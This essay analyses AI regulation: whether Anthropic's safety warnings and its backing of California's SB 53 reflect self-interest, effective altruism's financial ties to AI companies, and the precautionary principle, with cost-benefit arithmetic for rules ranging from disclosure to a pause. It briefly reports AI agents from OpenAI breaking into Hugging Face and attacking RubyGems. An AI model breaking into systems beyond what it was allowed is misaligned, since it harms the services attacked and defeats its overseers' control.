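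SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million provides a better, more specific answer. Suppose that complying costs $5 million a year. That would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million, but only 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. The exemption removes the burden from the small companies that would find it heaviest.

Anthropic (2025) praised this exemption when it endorsed the bill. Amodei said that he didn't want "to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. As for the "regulatory frenzy", most state AI laws deal with matters like deepfakes and chatbots and are unrelated to Anthropic's warnings.

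SB 53 could still give Anthropic an advantage over large rivals. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed, so its extra costs would be small. A large developer without a safety programme would have to build one. Anthropic said it supported the bill because, without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. A selfish company and a sincere one would both have supported the bill, so the endorsement doesn't show which Anthropic is.

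#### Approval before release

The charge became stronger as Anthropic's demands grew. Sacks repeated it in August 2026. He said Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily satisfy, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). By September, Anthropic was asking for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to stop unsafe models.

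A power to block releases could hurt small companies in a way that SB 53 does not. A start-up may run out of cash during a six-month delay that a rich developer can survive. Catalini, in *Intelligence wants to be free*, argues that without clear technical guidelines, government approval becomes a way to pick winners and also gives AI companies "someone to blame if a model goes rogue".

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are most at risk. If officials find a danger in a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can fix or withdraw it, but nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. A rule requiring a working off-switch for every copy of a powerful model would therefore in effect ban its open release. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan does not create this problem, because developers of open-weight models can publish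 one too.

Companies that sell access to closed models would profit from a ban on open-weight models because nobody can recall weights once they are released. But that is also the main safety argument for the ban. To judge whether a proposed rule protects the public or just shields companies from competition, legislators could ask whether it exempts weaker models and whether it sets a published test that an open-weight developer could pass.

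### Do warnings sell?

Andreessen suspected that some AI builders warn of catastrophe to make their work sound important. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Crilly (2026) reports in *Security expert* that in July 2026 a security expert dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its own models as "pure hype" and said the company presented itself as the only one that people could trust.

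Anthropic uses safety to distinguish itself. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that just before the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Daniela Amodei told the audience that its "safety-first" culture set it apart. The company's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the offering was still the largest on record. This is poor evidence that the warning was a sales pitch, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors may have bought in spite of the warning.

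Warnings have also cost the companies money. The export controls of 2026 kept Anthropic's newest models off the market until the company added safeguards. Another critic in Fortune's August report complained that Amodei was feeding public hostility to AI, helping opponents of data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. Investors in AI are asking him to be more optimistic, which they would not do if fear were simply good advertising.

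Talk of danger may well impress some customers and recruits while it alienates voters. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The advertising theory predicts that companies will stop such talk once it is obviously hurting them, but in the autumn of 2026 their leaders did the opposite.

### A seat where the rules are written

The trust theory fits the record best. According to a press release from California State Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even in its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement. Anthropic raised objections to SB 1047 and helped shape its final version.

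Companies can influence a bill by what they choose to discuss. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047 that said little about its whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). They focused on objections that attract more sympathy, such as the threat to start-ups and open-source developers. Business groups later got the audit requirement removed from SB 53, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called SB 1047's "watered-down successor".

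Research on the industry's influence supports the same conclusion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared capture would produce weak regulation or none, whereas Sacks fears it will produce too much. Interviews record what well-placed people think is happening, but can't measure how much a company changed a given law. However, the official list of amendments to SB 53 supports the experts' view.

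When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for fuller disclosure of tests than the bill required, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. These requests fit less neatly with self-interest, because a company satisfied with a law it already obeyed would not normally ask for someone to be able to tighten it. But Anthropic might expect those regulators to seek its advice.

### Was the slowdown about money?

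Wimbish and Dayen (2026) offer a different theory about the motive for Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, they suggest that the real reason could be the enormous sums that Anthropic and OpenAI spend. They also describe the political mood as "mass panic" and ask why legislators don't use existing laws.

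The financial theory can be spelled out as follows:

1. Each new generation of models costs more to develop than the last.
2. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals.
3. If all the leading companies slow down together, they all save money and nobody loses customers.
4. So a company short of money will call for a joint slowdown and give safety as the reason.

Economists would recognise step 3 as the logic of a cartel. Wimbish and Dayen use the word "cartelization" for a self-regulatory standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up. They also object to Amodei's suggestion that the biggest firms be allowed to coordinate. They are right to be suspicious, since competitors who are allowed to agree on the pace of research could easily agree on other things too. A limit that the government sets and enforces would carry less of this danger than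 one the companies negotiate among themselves.

Anthropic's accounts give the theory some support. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, and about $895 billion in spending commitments. However, those commitments give Anthropic a reason to keep growing, because it will owe much of the money whether or not its models improve.

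The timing also fits the theory poorly. Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of AI development eleven days after Anthropic had raised about $81 billion from its share sale. Altman responded to the September alarm by postponing OpenAI's own share sale, which is a strange choice for a company desperate for cash, unless he doubted that investors would pay enough. A shortage of cash can't explain why Demis Hassabis agreed with them either, because Google can pay for its AI research from its advertising revenue.

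A leading company could still support a slowdown out of self-interest, because if every company has to slow by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Anthropic had one of the two strongest public models when Amodei proposed his speed limits. If the limit applied only to the most advanced systems, slower rivals could catch up, and the proposal would hurt Anthropic. The details of a limit would therefore be better evidence of its sponsors' motives than its timing is.

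Whether existing law is enough is a separate question. Companies can already sue if an AI agent breaks into their computers, and regulators can already act against firms that deceive their customers. But these laws mostly work after someone has been harmed and has found out who caused it. Wimbish and Dayen mention a report that OpenAI's agents attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. If the law had required prompt reporting of the earlier attack, officials and other companies might have had a warning.

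### Too close to restrain the industry?

Other critics accuse effective altruists of being too friendly with AI companies to control them. Timnit Gebru (2022) made this argument just after ChatGPT appeared, writing in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that the movement was creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Connor Williams (2026) takes a similar view in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, but also thinks the movement is too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wants "humanists" to lead the opposition.

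*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives the fullest history of the ties between people who fear AI and the companies that build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on the company's board. He left after his wife and her brother founded Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his place. Sam Bankman-Fried later invested $500 million in Anthropic.

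Landau-Taylor overstates some of this, as when he writes that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's household "controls Anthropic", although the company has other founders and large outside investors. But the main facts are not in dispute. The failed attempt to dismiss Altman suggests that years of money and friendship had given the movement a vote on OpenAI's board, but not enough power to restrain the company.

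#### After the share sale

Anthropic's share sale has made the conflict of interest much larger. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) estimated that such sales could bring the movement tens of billions of dollars, far more than Coefficient Giving has ever given. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) objected that the sale had turned employees who are effective altruists, or sympathetic to them, into billionaires and multimillionaires. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Émile Torres, 2026) called the company "basically an EA organization".

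Suppose a donor who pays for campaigns on AI safety owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares. If a strict law halved the share price, the donor would have $500 million less to give away. Charities that hope for this money would have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if nobody asked them to. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares early and disclosing what they still hold.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in principle delay or stop the release of a model. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports doubts about this safeguard. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute notes that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. Ann Lipton, a law professor, says that the trust and the founders hold the power together, so outsiders must simply decide whether to trust them.

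So far the money has not stopped all criticism of Anthropic. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters for a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". This opposition weakens both Sacks's claim that a single network works for Anthropic and Williams's view that the movement cannot oppose the company. A better test of whether the money discourages criticism will come in a few years, when more safety groups depend on fortunes made from Anthropic's shares.

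#### Did safety campaigners speed AI up?

Landau-Taylor's most serious charge is that the people who feared superintelligence helped to bring it closer. By arguing that it was possible and would be immensely powerful, they persuaded entrepreneurs to try to build it, and then supplied them with investors and recruits. From 2015 the leaders of AI companies spoke and recruited at effective altruist conferences. He says that in 2013 he asked two leading figures in Yudkowsky's circle whether their campaign might speed AI up, and both admitted it was plausible. Some prominent campaigners have since regretted their part.

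This is good evidence that campaigners helped to start several important companies, but weaker evidence that AI would have come much later without them. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and the chips that train these models came from the video game market. Rival companies would probably have combined the two eventually. Campaigners may have sped up the industry by a few years or a few months, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

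Anthropic argues in its defence that safety-minded people have more influence at the front of the race than outside it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. This strategy has made safety promises more common. Rivals adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and three states have made such frameworks compulsory. But Anthropic also sells some of the most capable models in the world, which pressures those rivals to move faster, and it has not yet shown that its strategy has slowed the race.

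Landau-Taylor also predicts that campaigners who convince Washington of AI's power will get a military programme instead of restraint. The Pentagon does want powerful AI, but competition with China gives it enough reason to, and its officials have been denouncing effective altruists.

### What a self-interested warning is worth

A motive can make a warning useless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the next generation of AI agents will be dangerous, and a chief executive then warns that they will be. If he was 90 percent likely to say so whether or not it was true, because fear helps sell his company's products, the listener should still put the chance at 10 percent.

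Now suppose that he would give the warning with a probability of 90 percent if the danger were real and 45 percent if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the listener's estimate should rise to

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) ≈ 18 percent.

His profit motive explains why the figure doesn't rise further, but it is no reason to lower it below 10 percent. That would make sense only if he were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. The same calculation applies to an investor who says AI is safe and would lose money if people thought otherwise.

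Andreessen accepted that questioning motives was not enough, so he also argued about the danger itself. He wrote that AI has no goals and will not want to kill anyone, because it is not alive. This argument can be checked without knowing who profits from it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were not alive, which counts against his argument.

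## Should lawmakers act on a danger they cannot measure?

Lawmakers can defend a cheap rule on weak evidence if the danger might be enormous, but an expensive rule needs better evidence than anyone now has about AI. They can discount warnings from people who profit from them, but the danger may still be real. Because lawmakers can't measure its probability, they have to choose between the risk of acting too early and the risk of acting too late.

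### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Governments have mostly faced this choice in environmental law, where they developed the precautionary principle. It holds that lack of certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. The principle comes from German legislation on air pollution in the 1970s, and governments agreed on a well-known version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The Rio text covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for "cost-effective measures".

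Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, an analysis for the European Parliament, sorts the many definitions into three:

- **Minimal:** uncertainty does not excuse inaction, so lawmakers may act without complete evidence.
- **Median:** uncertainty justifies action, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect.
- **Maximal:** uncertainty obliges lawmakers to act until someone proves that there is no hazard.

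The minimal version of the precautionary principle is enough to justify California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety plans. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe comes close to the maximal version. According to Bourguignon, most experts do not think the principle requires bans or puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Critics of the principle usually attack a version that does both.

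### The case for trial and error

Thierer, a critic of the precautionary principle, defines it as the view that governments should keep people from using an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Nobody can prove that, so a government that followed the principle strictly would permit almost nothing new.

He borrows his main argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called precaution "trial without error". People learn what is dangerous by trying things, failing on a small scale and correcting the mistake. A government that forbids the trial prevents this learning and prolongs older dangers that the new technology might have reduced. For example, banning a new drug because it may have side effects leaves patients with the disease it might have treated.

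Such losses are hard to see. When Google announced Gmail in 2004, some privacy campaigners wanted to ban it from scanning emails to choose advertisements. Policymakers did not act, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people were using Gmail. If a ban had ended the service, those people would never have known what they had missed.

Thierer ranks the possible responses to a risky technology from the most restrictive to the least:

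1. **Prohibition**, such as a ban on a product.
2. **Anticipatory regulation**, such as licences or restrictive default settings.
3. **Resilience**, which means preparing people to cope, through education, transparency and labels.
4. **Adaptation**, which means learning to live with the risk through experience and new habits.

Societies rely on adaptation to deal with the danger of hammers, which anyone may buy even though some people have used them to kill. Thierer generally prefers resilience and adaptation for information technology, and he defends them with research on playgrounds. A study of 34 daycare centres found that stricter licensing codes, meant to prevent injuries, had made playgrounds less challenging and may have reduced children's exercise. Other researchers found that children who were hurt in a fall before age nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers.

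Dickinson makes a similar case about AI in a recent article, *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general laws on fraud, negligence and contract already apply to new machines, while special statutes tend to freeze early designs and protect established companies. When Mississippi made social networks check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state and another, Mastodon, said it lacked the means to comply. Agencies are also slow to correct a bad rule because changing it requires so many procedures.

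### Risks on both sides

In *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) makes the more fundamental objection that the precautionary principle is incoherent. Precautions create dangers of their own, so a strong version of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

Strict precaution forbids releasing a new AI model that might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but it also forbids withholding the model if it might help doctors find a treatment for that pathogen. Anyone who gets a clear answer from this principle must have ignored some of the risks. According to Sunstein, social pressure often determines which risks people notice.

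Sunstein still wants governments to prepare for disasters. He would replace the general principle with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, and have governments weigh costs and benefits closely. His objection does little to weaken the minimal version, which lets officials act under uncertainty without requiring them to eliminate every risk. But it does require supporters of an AI law to consider the catastrophes the law might cause as well as those it might prevent.

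### When nobody can try again

Thierer's playground example works because nearly every child who falls gets up. Trial and error requires people who survive the error and can correct it. Companies added lead to petrol from the 1920s to the 1990s, and scientists have since associated heavy exposure with brain damage in children. Governments learned from this mistake, though too late for many of the children, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

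In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) conclude that governments have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They concede that scientists don't agree on how probable extinction is, and that most experts who warn of it don't call it likely. But they argue that if the harm is irreversible, a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

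Their legal claim is open to dispute, because lawyers disagree about whether precaution is a general principle of international law, as Bourguignon reports. A duty to act on any risk above zero would also help little in practice, since it wouldn't settle how much a government should spend or which freedoms it should restrict.

Some critics reject the special treatment of irreversible harm. Burnett (2009), in *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare*, cites Julian Morris's argument that all change is irreversible, because nobody can restore the world exactly as it was. This is true, but it doesn't justify treating all harms alike, since a company can compensate its customers for a week without electricity but cannot compensate those who die.

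Dickinson's reliance on existing law has a similar problem. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to be careful.

Much therefore depends on whether smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. If they do, developers and officials can learn from them, as they could from the Hugging Face breach. If the first serious failure is itself the catastrophe, only prevention will help. The breach is some evidence that smaller accidents come first, but it can't show that they would precede every kind of disaster.

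### False alarms and ignored warnings

Supporters of precaution often cite the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of case studies. In most of them, including those on leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and tobacco smoke, people ignored evidence of danger. Because the agency mostly chose warnings that had proved right, the collection can't show how often warnings prove wrong.

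One chapter addresses this problem. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
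|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

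However, four in 88 is not a rate of false alarms, because most of the cases came from a few works by critics of regulation and are not a random sample of rules. If all 32 unsettled cases had led to regulation and later proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36. A ban can help keep a case unsettled, because researchers can't study the long-term effects of a product that nobody uses. But Hansen and Tickner found that regulation had prompted a good deal of new research in all four false alarms.

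In an opinion piece on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance complained that the definition was too restrictive and the test of "high confidence" subjective. Hansen and Tickner admit that it is partly subjective. The Alliance was wrong to say that they had treated the safety of the MMR vaccine as an open question, since they left the vaccine out only because no government had restricted it. But the MMR case exposes a weakness in their definition, because an alarm can do harm without producing any law, as it did when frightened British parents had fewer of their children vaccinated.

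The definition also excludes rules that cost too much for a real but small danger, and such rules are one of the most common complaints about regulation. The review is therefore good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but weaker evidence that precaution was usually worth the cost.

#### A false alarm that may have been a good bet

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

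Ford's decision looks better when judged only by what he knew at the time. The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If we ignore inflation and side effects, a 2 percent chance of preventing another like it was worth $135 million. Acting on an alarm can therefore be reasonable even if the alarm proves false.

One of Ford's advisers suggested the more cautious option of making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, which would have spared people the side effects. The head of the Center for Disease Control reportedly thought that distributing it would then take too long.

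### How small a chance is worth paying for?

Legislators can do a similar calculation for an AI rule:

smallest worthwhile cut in the yearly chance of harm = yearly cost of the rule ÷ damage if the harm occurs

With invented figures, a rule that costs $50 million a year has to achieve the following:

- To pay for itself against a harm of $1 billion, it must cut the yearly chance by 5 percentage points ($50 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.05).
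- Against a harm of $1 trillion, it need cut the chance by only 1 in 20,000 ($50 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.00005).

SB 53 sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage. If no AI disaster ever did more damage than that, this rule would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a disaster were at least 5 percent. Most of the case for the rule therefore depends on the possibility of much larger disasters.

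The simple calculation counts only what companies and officials spend. If the rule also delays products that would have brought the public $950 million a year in benefits, its real cost is $1 billion. To justify that cost, it must cut the chance of the trillion-dollar harm by 1 in 1,000, twenty times the reduction needed in the simple calculation. Thierer makes the same point, without the numbers, about Gmail. The lost benefits are the hardest figure to estimate.

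The probabilities are unreliable too. Researchers ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, but the calculation also requires an estimate of how much a particular rule would reduce that likelihood. If the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar harm is 1 in 1,000, the original $50 million rule pays for itself by removing a twentieth of the danger, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it can't pay for itself even by removing all of it. Experts can't reliably tell such small chances apart. The forecasting panel's estimate for 2030 varied about twelvefold with the assumed pace of AI progress.

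A rule can also increase the danger, perhaps by driving developers to a country with weaker safeguards. Such a rule is worse when the possible harm is larger.

### Pascal's mugging

The larger the imagined loss, the less a rule has to reduce the chance of it to justify the rule's cost. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, the $50 million rule has to cut the yearly chance by only 1 in 20 million, and no one could ever show that it had failed to do so. Burnett notes that several scholars have compared such arguments to Pascal's wager, the claim that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

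Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers most alarmed about AI, coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a version of Pascal's wager with finite numbers. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives in return. The passer-by is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he multiplies the tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth by the number of lives, he may decide to hand over the wallet. If he still hesitates, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Most people conclude that something has gone wrong with the reasoning, though philosophers disagree about what.

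Supporters of rapid AI development can use the same trick by imagining a future plague that only advanced AI could stop and concluding that even a day's delay is intolerable. If both sides may invent losses without limit, the result depends on which side imagines the larger loss.

Many warnings about AI don't depend on Pascal's mugging, in which a huge possible loss outweighs its tiny probability. A person who honestly puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent is reasoning like someone who insures a house against fire. The objection is much stronger against longtermist arguments that multiply a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk by trillions of future lives. Legislators can protect themselves by asking whether a rule would still be worthwhile if the loss were a thousand times smaller, and which steps on the way to the disaster anyone has observed.

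### From disclosure to a pause

Proposed AI laws differ greatly in how much harm they would do if the danger turned out not to be real, and in how easily a legislature could undo them.

| Measure | Main cost | How easily a legislature could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans | Staff time, and some risk of revealing secrets | Easily, though companies can't take back what they have published |
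| Incident reporting | Staff time, and officials to read the reports | Easily, and the records would still be useful |
| Independent audits | Fees, and outsiders' access to confidential systems | Fairly easily, though auditors would have a reason to resist |
| Licensing | Delays to new models, which hurt small companies most | With difficulty, because licence holders gain from keeping rivals out |
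| A pause | The benefits of models that nobody builds in the meantime | Work could restart, but a country might not recover a lost lead |

A person can consistently accept the first two measures and reject the last, because a more expensive measure must reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reporting scheme costs $5 million a year and a pause costs the public $500 billion a year in lost benefits. To justify those costs against a trillion-dollar harm, the scheme must cut the yearly chance of the harm by 1 in 200,000, and the pause must cut it by 50 percentage points.

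Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 should reject the pause even if it would remove all of the danger, but should accept the reporting scheme if it removes just 0.5 percent. At those odds, the pause would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least $500 trillion, so its supporters have to assume either a much higher probability or a disaster close to extinction.

Disclosure and incident reports also provide some of the evidence that legislators lack. A legislature can tighten the law if the reports show that agents often escape control, or relax it if several years pass without serious incidents. Hansen and Tickner recommend building such reviews into the original decision. An expiry date would be one way to do this and would partly answer Dickinson's worry about rules that nobody updates. Licensing is harder to try out this way, because officials would need a reliable test for telling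 a safe model from a dangerous one before issuing the first licence.

People who expect a sudden catastrophe have good reason to find light measures such as reporting inadequate, because a developer could disclose everything the law requires and still lose control of its model. Hansen and Tickner similarly warn that governments should fund research in addition to rules that reduce risk, not instead of them.

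Several critics of alarm and of strict AI laws accept limited measures. Thierer lists transparency and labelling among his preferred responses, and he thinks a ban may be right for something as dangerous as uranium. He would allow anticipatory regulation of information technology in limited circumstances, if there is evidence of clear harm or market failure. But he says governments can't force resilience on people, so he might prefer voluntary disclosure to a legal duty.

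Dean Ball and Fei-Fei Li, who both opposed SB 1047, later supported milder measures. Dickinson would be harder to persuade, because he thinks legal responses to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and a law written for a handful of AI developers is not general.
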